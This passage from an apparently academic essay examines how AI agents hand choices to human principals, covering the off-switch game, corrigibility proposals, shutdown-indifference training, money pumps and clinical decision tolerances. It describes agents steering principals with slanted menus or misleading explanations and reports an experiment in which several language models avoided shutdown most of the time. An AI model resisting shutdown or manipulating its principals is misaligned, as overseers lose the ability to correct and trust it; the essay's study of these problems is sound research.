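Yudkowsky also objected that explaining a plan is itself a hard problem. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist may be unable to verify that a proposed protein will fold as the software predicts. The software therefore has to select what to show the user, and someone has to define what makes a selection good. If the software selects explanations that lead to good results, it may show users a false explanation because it leads them to choose well. If it selects predictions that turn out to be correct, it may favor self-fulfilling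 ones. For example, a prediction that a shop will close within a year could lead the owner to give up and close it.

Karnofsky was right that separating calculation from action gives people a chance to stop a bad plan. But he takes the user-friendly summary for granted, and the user's control depends on that summary. Summarizing gets harder as the options get more complex. A full table of probabilities for A and B fits on a few lines, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to include. An explanation of a plan for a new drug would have to leave out nearly everything the software had computed.

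### Separating the systems that propose from those that assess

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests that developers score an adviser's plan on how well it would work if the client accepted it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if accepted and nothing otherwise. Clients accept it 60% of the time after an honest description and 95% of the time if the description leaves out the risks. An adviser scored on results averages 6 with the honest description and 9.5 with the misleading one. Under Drexler's proposal, both descriptions would score 10, so the adviser would have nothing to gain by manipulating the client.

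It gains nothing from being accurate either, because the description doesn't affect the score. Drexler also warns that competition may reward systems that give appealing but harmful advice, because companies profit when people use their products.

Drexler's other safeguard is to have several different systems propose plans and others criticize them. He argues that the systems would struggle to collude if there were many of them, with different histories and information, and if any one critic could expose a deception. In a later essay, Drexler adds a third group of systems to carry out the plans within set budgets and schedules. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on a series of articles, assigns the choice among plans to people, while AI critics point out problems and clarify trade-offs.

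Independent proposers can weaken the agenda setter in the budget example. If one official proposes 80, a rival who wants a smaller budget can propose 70, and the voter will prefer it. The first official can then propose 60, and further offers can move the budget toward 50. But if both officials want to spend as much as possible, neither gains by undercutting the other, and both can propose 80. Designers could restore the competition by rewarding each system for having its proposal chosen. This would also reward misleading descriptions, so the designers would need critics whose rewards do not depend on which proposal wins.

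Drexler allows a single capable model to fill several of these roles. But copies of one model are similar, and he lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. They might also overlook the same option without colluding. Critics who see only the finished proposals cannot tell that a good one is missing, so at least one critic should be assigned to search for missing options.

### Whose control?

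*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for meaningful control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. On this account, giving a person the final choice does not guarantee meaningful control.

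Suppose a principal needs 10 to repay a loan. An agent that removes project A from the menu fails to track the principal's reasons, because none of the remaining options leads to A. Tracing fails if nobody realizes that the filter ignores the rest of the principal's wealth when it assesses the project's return.

However, the account covers control by any human, not just the principal. A designer could fully understand the system and accept responsibility for it, and the system could respond faithfully to the designer's reasons. The menu would then be under meaningful human control, though the principal who chose from it might have very little control.

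*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) examines how principals come to want the options they are offered. "Opting" is Ullmann-Margalit's term for facing a life-changing, irreversible decision while knowing that it rules out other lives. Ji argues that AI can make people feel they are opting when they are only selecting from paths that a system has made to look realistic or responsible. This can happen even when they have plenty of options. In one of Ji's examples, a student chooses computer science when AI makes the degree look valuable, and the same technology then reorganizes the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to.

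Ji wants AI systems to disclose the values they assume and the alternatives they make less visible. Institutions should record the assumptions behind a recommendation and help people return to paths they gave up because of it.

Ji makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs. Ji also accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to, so an influenced choice may still be the person's own. Ji is more persuasive in arguing that people without good advisers are most at risk. A menu may be their only guide to what is possible, while people with good advisers can treat it as one suggestion among several.

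### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most software for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

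Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 gives overseers the power to refuse, and its provisions on understanding the system should help them see when to refuse. But the article does not require the system to show them alternatives. Hiring software that proposed only Arun could comply if the committee understood the software's limits and could reject him, even if the committee never learned that Bing was just as strong a candidate. The committee would be in much the same position as the voter who can only accept or reject a budget.

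### Five conditions an auditor can test

A principal's control depends on a complete menu, real differences between the options, accurate descriptions, the power to refuse them all and the power to add others. An auditor can test each of these:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Complete menu | Run the decision rule again on every option the agent considered, and look for permissible ones missing from the menu |
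| Real differences | Replace the principal's choices with random ones, and measure how much worse the results are by the principal's own standards |
| Accurate descriptions | Compare predictions with results, and show different people the same options in a different order or wording |
| Power to refuse all | Reject every option, and record what the agent does next and what the refusal costs |
| Power to add | Submit an option the agent left out, and check that it gets the same assessment as the others and that the agent carries it out if chosen |

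The test for real differences works only for principals who can say which results they prefer. If a principal is torn, the auditor can ask whether the options differ in ways that matter to them. The auditor should also expect some failures on completeness when the permissible set is too large for anyone to read, which a later section discusses.

The value of being able to refuse depends on what happens afterward. A principal who keeps the money after rejecting every project can wait for better options, but almost any project will look acceptable if the principal would lose the money when a deadline passes.

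The principal needs the power to add options even when the menu passes the completeness test, because that test covers only the options the agent considered. The principal may know about another project from a colleague or from previous work.

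## Whether the agent will hand over the choice and leave it alone

A complete and accurate menu gives the principal no control if the agent never presents it. If the filter leaves projects A and B, the agent can invest in A, invest in B, or ask. The decision rule therefore has to assess asking like any other option.

If the agent thinks the principal is equally likely to pick either project, asking leads to a return of 4 with probability 0.25, 10 with probability 0.5 and 20 with probability 0.25.

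| Option | At least 4 | At least 10 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invest in B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

No option dominates another, so the rule permits all three. An agent follows the rule whether it asks or invests in B without telling anyone.

The rule may even forbid asking if the delay lowers returns. Suppose it lowers every return by 0.1. While the agent is unsure of the answer, it may still ask, because asking can return 19.9, which A cannot, and is more likely than B to return at least 9.9. But if the agent is certain that the principal will pick A, asking guarantees 9.9, which A dominates. The rule therefore forbids an agent that predicts its principal perfectly from asking, although Chang argues that a prediction cannot replace the choice.

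These calculations treat the principal's answer as random. But a principal who has to repay a loan of 10 will not pick at random. People tend to choose what is good for them, and a fair assessment of asking has to account for that.

### When deferring pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds this fact into a simple model. A robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

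Suppose an action is worth 10 to the human if it suits them and −10 if it doesn't, and the robot is 70% sure that it does. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 if they always know what suits them, because they block the action exactly when it would do harm. The table also covers humans who make the wrong decision 10% or 40% of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 10% errors | Wait, 40% errors |
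|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting beats acting if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain about U has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

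If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The last term is the robot's expected loss if lightning, rather than a person, reversed its choice. The robot is better off waiting only if it is uncertain enough, and the human responsive enough, to make up for that loss. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool would not benefit from waiting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

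Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The incentive can also disappear if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants. It might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. An investment agent could look up the principal's loan in bank records. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a robot that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown.

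The robot in this game waits because it expects to learn something from the answer, so in this model an agent has no reason to ask a principal who is truly undecided between A and B.

### Deferring to someone who cannot rank the options

Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to people with incomplete preferences. The human first reports some preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate what the human values. The robot then finds a new option that might improve on the status quo. It can implement the option immediately, do nothing, or defer to the human, who accepts the new option or keeps the status quo.

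When the human has a single utility function, the results resemble those of the original game. Deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if the human makes errors and the robot is certain. If the robot is penalized for sending messages, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalize the robot for communicating with them.

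Forcing people to rank options they cannot compare makes the problem worse. Benavoli and colleagues model a rational person who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight that varies slightly each time. Suppose the hiring committee chooses this way. Arun scores 9 for productivity and 5 for creativity, and Bing scores the reverse. If the committee's weight on productivity averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, Arun wins whenever the weight is above 50%, which happens about 84% of the time.

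A robot that assumes the committee has one complete ranking will conclude that the committee prefers Arun but chooses wrongly 16% of the time. If the robot is 90% sure that Arun is the better choice, and the stakes are equal, it will hire him without asking, because its 10% chance of error is lower than the committee's. But the committee has made no mistakes, and it would always choose a candidate who was better on both scores. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the preference data used to train language models generally has the same flaw, since people comparing two answers must pick one.

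Their solution is to let people say they cannot compare two options, and to have the robot keep a separate score for each utility function. They prove that no other action then dominates deferring to a rational person, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

Deferring does worse when the person makes errors. If the robot is certain, another action dominates deferring. If it is uncertain, whether deferring is better depends on the case. Benavoli and colleagues limit these results to cases where one action is strictly better than another. If Bing has the job and the committee mistakenly replaces him with Arun a quarter of the time, deferring averages 6 for productivity and 8 for creativity, and neither candidate beats that on both scores.

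In another version of the model, a person with one utility function can report that they can't tell two similar options apart, and the robot deducts a small penalty for this vague answer. With this penalty, deciding by itself dominates deferring if the robot already knows the person's values.

The result for rational people allows the robot to defer but does not require it to. Suppose again that Bing has the job, and that the committee is rational and cannot rank him against Arun. In the model, people keep the status quo unless the new option is better, so deferring and doing nothing both lead to Bing, with scores of 5 and 9. Implementing the new option leads to Arun, with scores of 9 and 5. None of the three actions dominates another, so a robot that replaces Bing with Arun without asking breaks no rule. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position remains undecided and takes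 no action. That convention is sensible, but a designer would have to add it because it does not follow from dominance.

They also simulated 1,000 people with randomly generated utility functions, each of whom sent the robot 30 error-prone preferences. One version of the robot calculated only the most likely utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would. Three others tracked their uncertainty in different ways. The robot with the single estimate never deferred, while the other three made broadly similar decisions. This confirms what Benavoli and colleagues had already proved. But each simulated person had only one utility function, so the experiment does not show how the robots would treat people who cannot rank their options.

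### No reason to steer, but no rule against it

If the agent does ask, and it maximizes average return, it has a reason to make B look attractive, because B has the higher average. An agent with no preference between the projects has no such reason.

But a rule that permits both projects may also permit steering the principal. Suppose the principal chooses A half the time when given a neutral menu, but only 10% of the time when given a slanted one. The neutral menu then gives a 75% chance of returning at least 10 and a 25% chance of returning 20. For the slanted menu, those chances are 55% and 45%. Neither menu dominates the other, so the agent may use either. It may use the slanted menu even if preparing it lowers every return by 0.1, because that menu still offers the better chance of a high return.

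The way an agent selects proposals can also give it a reason to steer the person's choice. Benavoli and colleagues compare a robot that looks for the greatest improvement on the status quo with one that looks for the proposal the person is most likely to accept. They call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to many messages, and companies that charge by use profit from them. If the second robot knows what a rational person values, it will propose anything better than the status quo, since the person would accept it. An agent trained to win acceptance may have no preference between A and B but still prefer whichever presentation gets a quick yes.

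### A fixed duty to ask

The simplest remedy is to stop using the rule to decide whether the agent asks. Instead, the agent must ask whenever more than one option is permissible, no matter how burdensome asking is or how sure the agent is of the answer.

An agent could still avoid the duty by leaving only one option. It could stop searching after finding B, or let the deadline for A pass. So the constraint has to cover how the agent searches and whether it keeps options open.

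Someone also has to decide which choices are worth asking about. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) finds that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision to an AI system only if it is almost perfectly aligned. Delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense even with significant misalignment, if the system has more accurate beliefs or can do things the principal cannot. A principal could therefore reasonably let an agent make routine purchases without asking, without giving it general permission to decide.

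A fixed duty has a drawback when people make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent acting on a person's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. The principal with the loan might pick B by accident, and an obedient agent would carry that out. This objection is much weaker when the principal is truly torn.

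### Putting the principal's instruction first

Designers could instead give obedience so much weight that nothing else can outweigh it, an approach Benavoli and colleagues consider for shutdown commands. A large finite bonus for obeying is not enough. If the bonus is 100 and each remaining task is worth 40, an agent with three tasks left gains more by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

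Lexical priority avoids both problems by giving each option two scores, one for obedience and one for the task. The agent compares obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties. The obedience score depends on what the person has said, so stopping scores 1 after an order to stop and 0 after an order to continue. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) gives an everyday example of such a conditional preference. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked.

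For a reserved choice, the agent would be instructed to ask the principal whenever several options are permissible, then carry out the answer. Asking would become the only permissible action, even if it carried a penalty of 0.1 and even if the agent knew what the principal would say.

Absolute priority works badly when obedience is uncertain. If the agent could raise the chance that its question reached the principal from 99.9% to 99.99%, it would do so however much this harmed the investment. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that may never kill and so refuses to drive to get coffee, because any drive might kill someone. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and something else, such as a human pilot, can take over. An instruction to ask about hard choices is less clear, and they leave how to build such priorities to future work.

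In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five goals: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi adds up weighted scores for these goals, capping the task score and choosing weights that keep lower goals from outweighing deference. The best policy is then always to wait for the human, however error-prone they are. If the agent has to learn the scores, the probability of a failure in a single round is at most a constant times the combined error in learning and planning.

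This agent would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi shows that an obedient agent can still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit assumes they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

Writing the priority into a prompt gives no such guarantee. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said this instruction took priority over all others. Benavoli and colleagues add that most of the models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which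 is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. When researchers at DeepMind explained to three leading models how to shut down, the resistance disappeared, so some of it probably came from unclear instructions.

### Training an agent to lack a preference

Thorstad restates the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under several standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome without shutdown, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome with shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs in which they are shut down at different times. An agent would still have preferences between runs with the same shutdown time, so it could pursue a goal.

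During training, the agent earns less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose the length at random. Thornley counts this as a lack of preference. He and his colleagues report that the method works in simple agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Thornley's proposal also relies on a principle he expects competent agents to follow: an agent with no preference between two results will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose an agent that allows shutdown earns 1 if it stops early and 3 if it stops late, and has a 90% chance of stopping early. Resisting lowers each amount by 1, to 0 and 2, but also cuts the chance of stopping early to 10%. Resisting has the higher average, 1.8 against 1.2. But Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for stopping early and stopping late. Allowing shutdown earns more in both cases, so the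 agent does not resist.

A designer could try the same method on reserved choices by training the agent to have no preference about which permissible project the principal picks, while still preferring that the chosen project go well. If slanting the menu lowers every return by 0.1, the neutral menu is better whichever project the principal picks, so the agent uses it instead of the slanted menu, which dominance alone did not rule out.

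However, the agent would still steer the principal if doing so gave it a higher return whichever project the principal picked. Suppose the slanted menu is shorter, and writing it raises every return by 0.1. The agent will then use that menu, even though it pushes most principals toward B. Thornley acknowledges a similar problem with shutdown, where his agents may take reckless actions that make an early shutdown very likely.

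The same principle also discourages asking. Both asking and tossing a coin leave A and B possible. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, tossing the coin is better whichever project results, so the agent tosses it. Training of this kind can remove a motive to steer, but the agent would still need a separate duty to ask. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance.

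### What a ban on steering would have to say

A duty to ask therefore needs a constraint on how the agent asks. Honesty is an obvious candidate, but Nayebi's truthfulness score doesn't penalize omissions. The score is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise, so an agent scores +1 if its menu mentions B's higher average but leaves out B's 50% chance of returning 4. An agent that says nothing also scores +1.

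Banning all influence would go too far, because telling principals that B may return only 4 will, and should, lead some of them to choose A.

A designer could limit how far the agent's menu may shift the principal's choice from the one they would make given a standard, full description of the options. Someone would have to write that description. The agent would have to predict what the principal would choose with the menu and with the description, and it could also use those predictions to steer the choice.

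Another approach is to restrict how the agent produces the menu. One system could find the permissible options, and a second system, with no access to predictions about the principal, could describe them in random order using a fixed template. The second system could not tailor the menu to push a particular person toward B, but the template could still favor B for everyone, for example by listing average returns before worst cases.

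## When one choice follows another

An agent that always asks and describes the options fairly can still let its principal lose money over successive choices. Suppose project A has improved and now pays a certain 10.5, while B still pays 4 or 20 with equal probability. The principal holds A, and someone offers B in exchange. Neither project dominates the other, so the principal may swap. Then someone offers the original A, which pays 10, in exchange for B. Again neither dominates, so the principal may swap. The principal now has 10 but could have kept 10.5 by doing nothing.

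Philosophers call such a series a money pump, because whoever makes the offers can repeat them. If each round trip costs 0.5, twelve of them reduce the certain payment from 10.5 to 4.5, and the dominance filter permits every swap. It blocks the thirteenth round trip because B dominates a certain 4. The ensemble of two utility functions ranks B above any certain payment below about 8.9, so it would stop the pump after three round trips, with the payment at 9.

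The same thing can happen without any swaps. Suppose the principal invests in one project each year and cares only about the total. A pays 10.5 this year and 10 next year, and B pays 4 or 20 in either year. Choosing B this year and A next year gives a total of 14 or 30. The opposite order gives 14.5 or 30.5, which is better in either case, even though both projects were permissible each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* concludes more generally that choices between incommensurable options can each be defensible and yet together serve a person's lasting concerns badly.

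### Forced losses and permitted ones

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if the agent may go along but could refuse at some step. The swap example is non-forcing, since the principal could have kept the 10.5 or stayed with B. A principal who tossed a coin at each step would incur the loss one time in four. The pump is therefore an unreliable way to exploit anyone, because the other side may end up having only traded B for A.

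Gustafsson still considers it irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, but he thinks the mistake is the first swap. By the second swap, the loss of the 10.5 is a sunk cost, and only B and the 10 should matter. He therefore argues for caution at the start, when one should not give up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything better.

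This caution prevents the loss in the swap example but makes a forcing pump possible. Suppose the principal holds the 10.5 and knows that four offers will come one at a time. Accepting any offer ends the series, and a principal who declines all four keeps the 10.5.

| Offer | What the principal gets by accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | A certain 10.2 |
| 2 | A certain 10 |
| 3 | B, which pays 4 or 20 |
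| 4 | A worse version of B, which pays 3.9 or 19.9 |

A cautious principal reasons backward from the last offer. Offer 4 and the 10.5 are unranked, so the principal might take either. Declining offer 3 therefore risks ending with the worse version of B and cannot lead to anything better than B, so a cautious principal has to accept B. This means that the choice at offer 2 is effectively between 10 and B, and the principal might again take either. Declining offer 1 therefore risks ending with 10 and cannot lead to anything better than 10.2. The principal has to accept 10.2, losing 0.3 compared with the 10.5.

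Gustafsson's argument that rational preferences must be complete assumes that a choice should depend only on the options that remain. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the 10.5 for B, this agent refuses the 10. It can also safely decline all four offers, because after declining 10.2 it will not accept 10, and after declining B it will not accept the worse version of B.

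Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance, and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent moves on to a later stage only if an option there is no worse than anything it is giving up, so it always has an acceptable option left.

Gustafsson's point about sunk costs is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires. But a designer doesn't need to answer that question to build an agent that remembers what it has turned down.

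### A rule for choosing among whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proposes a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. It applies to plans that specify what to do in every situation that might arise. At any point in a series of choices, a plan is permissible if it passes a filter on the plans still available and no other plan that passes was better at an earlier point.

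The filter comes from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It applies the usual rule for incomplete preferences, then removes any remaining option that is exactly as good as one already removed. The extra removal makes no difference when preferences are transitive, as they are under stochastic dominance, so the investment agent would use its ordinary filter, but on plans instead of projects.

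The swap example has three plans: keep the 10.5, take B and stay with it, or take B and then swap it for 10. Keeping the 10.5 is better than ending with 10, so only the first two plans are permissible. An agent that has taken B therefore refuses to swap it for 10, even though B and 10 are unranked.

Petersen proves that if an agent's preferences contain no cycles, no series of offers with certain outcomes can force it into a loss, even if it looks only one step ahead. In the four-offer series, such an agent would decline 10.2 because it would compare that offer only with the 10.5. An agent that knows the series and follows the rule also avoids losses that its preferences permit but do not force. Every plan it may follow leads to a result that no other available result beats.

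The proof extends to series with chance events if an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. Agents that apply the rule by reasoning backward from the end don't need this condition. But all the results for uncertain series assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. They also rule out only foreseeable losses, so an agent that keeps B may still get 4.

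### Does the rule remove too many options?

The rule might exclude more and more options until the agent behaves as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling. An agent that has given up the 10.5 for B and then always refuses the 10 looks as if it prefers B to the 10.

Petersen replies that the agent has not lost any option it had at the start, because ending with 10 was never permissible while the 10.5 was available. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off toward the water, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the hay.

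In a comment on the article, John Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that a single choice does not reveal a preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

Wentworth's objection is more serious for the reserving design. Suppose an agent decides by itself to take B and stay with it, and only then begins to apply its duty to ask. The rule permits only one option at each later step, so the agent never has a choice to refer to its principal. The duty to ask therefore has to apply before the first step, when the agent chooses its plan.

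Petersen accepts that trammelling can occur when options appear that the agent did not foresee. Suppose it takes B without expecting anyone to offer the 10. When the offer comes, an agent following a version of the rule that takes the earlier 10.5 into account rejects it, even though all three options were never available at once.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect for series of choices without chance events. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, the best option in each class always remains permissible against the best in the others. With five classes, for example, the agent always has at least five options that it need not rank.

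The investment agent cannot rely on this limit, because its options do not fall into such classes. A and B both dominate a guaranteed 3, which would put all three in one class, yet A and B are unranked against each other. A weaker result does apply, which is that options unranked against each other all remain permissible as long as no other option beats any of them.

### Plans, shorter menus and warnings

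A human principal can't be programmed to follow Petersen's rule, but an agent can use the rule to decide what to show them. It could offer whole plans at the start, remove options from later menus based on earlier choices, or warn the principal and let them proceed.

| Approach | Menu at the start | Menu after taking B | Can the principal end with 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plans | Keep 10.5, or take B and stay with it | None | No |
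| Shorter menus | Keep 10.5, or take B | B only | No |
| Warnings | Keep 10.5, or take B | B or 10, with a warning | Yes |

A menu of whole plans gives the principal the most control over the final result, because they can see where each first step leads. But the agent has to know the series of choices in advance, and the principal has to decide everything at the beginning, when they know least. The menu also grows quickly, since ten successive choices between two projects allow up to 1,024 plans.

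Shortening the menu as the series goes on avoids the long list, but the principal gives up an option without knowing it unless the agent explains at the start that taking B rules out the 10. The menu would also be empty if B's developer canceled the project and only the 10 was left, because the 10 is worse than the 10.5 the principal turned down. Thornley's proof excludes this case by assuming that the agent knows all the offers in advance. In practice, the agent would need a fallback, such as filtering the remaining options as if the series had just begun.

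With warnings, the principal keeps control of each step but can still incur the loss. If Gustafsson is right that the first swap is the mistake, the agent should warn the principal before that swap, while they can still keep the 10.5. A warning before the second swap comes too late to save the 0.5 and could do harm, because a principal who now needs a safe 10 might hold on to B to avoid admitting a loss.

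Repeated offers are different because a principal who has made one round trip can still avoid the next eleven. The case for shortening the menu is also stronger here, since few principals would object if their agent refused to let an outsider repeatedly charge them 0.5 for returning to the same project.

### Changing one's mind and slipping

A principal who swaps B for 10 may have forgotten about the 10.5, may have a new loan to repay, or may have become more cautious about risk. The agent sees the same two swaps in each case.

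One plan is to take B but swap it for A if a loan falls due. Keeping the 10.5 does not dominate this plan, because the plan still offers a chance of 20. If the agent and the principal thought of this possibility at the start, the second swap carries out the plan.

A change in the principal's attitude to risk is harder to handle, because Petersen's proofs assume stable preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes people who serve their lasting concerns badly from people who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, and suggests that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for the second group. The newly cautious investor is in between. They still want more money, so the 0.5 is a loss, but it is also what they pay to leave a gamble they no longer want. An agent that removed the 10 from the menu would hold them to an attitude to risk they have given up.

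To tell a slip from a change of mind, the agent can ask what has changed since the first swap. Asking whether the principal regrets that swap would not help, because someone who forgot about the 10.5 and someone who has become cautious both wish they had kept it. If the principal mentions a loan or a new attitude to risk, or reports a commitment of the kind Chang describes, the agent should leave the 10 on the menu. If nothing has changed, the agent can remind the principal why they took B. A principal who is torn between the projects may have no reason to give, and then a warning protects them while leaving the decision to them.

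### Several principals in one series

Suppose one trustee of a family fund swaps the 10.5 for B, and her successor swaps B for the 10. She likes B best, then the 10.5, then the 10. He likes the 10.5 best, then the 10, then B. Neither makes a mistake or changes their mind, and each swaps for something they prefer. Yet both prefer the 10.5 to the 10 that the fund ends up with.

If the first trustee had known what her successor would do, she would have kept the 10.5. An agent can therefore prevent the joint loss by telling each principal who will choose next and what that person is likely to want. Reducing the successor's menu to B would also prevent the loss, but it would let whoever chooses first decide for everyone and leave the successor with the option he likes least.

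The trustees could also agree in advance to keep the 10.5. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) show how such agreements can help people who each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Pizza | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

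John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose chances to make these two exchanges arise equally often. With the vetoes, the friends get mushroom and anchovy half the time each, which is worth 1.5 on average to John and 2 to David. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. If one chance arises more often than the other, the contract can use a random draw to decide whether each veto lapses, so that both friends still gain.

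Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones. Petersen disputes this for a single agent, which can avoid dominated results by planning. For a group, the contract produces a real gain, but each member gives up some control over later choices, and a successor whom nobody has appointed yet cannot agree to it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two people who expect different offers may not find terms that suit them both.

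### How small losses add up

A series of choices can also weaken the worst-case guarantee, even if the principal never makes a swap. If every menu contains only options close to the best, each choice may fall only slightly short of the best, but the losses add up.

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, using records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, clinicians choose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The records cover 72 hours per patient, or up to 18 decisions.

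A simple method permits a treatment if its value is within the tolerance of the best one, assuming all later treatments will be optimal. But the clinician may choose a slightly worse treatment every time. Suppose only survival counts, the tolerance is 5%, and each choice reduces the patient's chance of survival by 5% of its current level. After 18 choices, the chance is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of what it could have been, so a patient who could have had an 80% chance has about 32%. Keeping the total loss within 5% would require a tolerance of less than 0.3% for each choice.

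The conservative policy described earlier avoids this by assuming that later choices will lose as much as the tolerance allows. When the only reward is survival at the end, this assumption makes the policy permit only optimal treatments until the last decision, so clinicians have almost no choice.

Tang and colleagues propose a less restrictive method, called near-greedy, which tests each action against the worst result that the later menus actually allow. Suppose a two-year plan offers projects worth 50 or 47 in the first year and 50 or 48 in the second, and the total must be within 5% of the best possible total, 100. The conservative policy is calculated as if the second year could bring only 47.5, so it excludes the 47, which would give a total of 94.5. The near-greedy method uses the worst project available in the second year, which is worth 48, so it permits the 47 because the total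 is at least 95. They prove that this method always gives exactly one policy if situations never recur and rewards are never negative. If situations can recur, there may be no policy that satisfies its conditions.

Both methods fix the menu for each situation in advance, regardless of the principal's earlier choices. An agent could instead keep a running total of the value the principal has given up, which lets the principal, rather than the designer, decide when to use the tolerance. In the earlier version of the two-year plan, the lower-value projects were worth 46 and 48, and no fixed menu could include both. With a running total, a principal who takes the 46 uses 4 of the 5 points available, so the agent removes the 48 from the second menu. A principal who takes the 50 can still choose the 48 later.

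Besides keeping a running account, the agent should limit the loss at each step in proportion to what the patient could still achieve. Tang and colleagues warn that a fixed margin can be acceptable for a healthy patient and devastating for a sick one. A loss of five percentage points reduces a 90% chance of survival only slightly, but it cuts a 10% chance in half.

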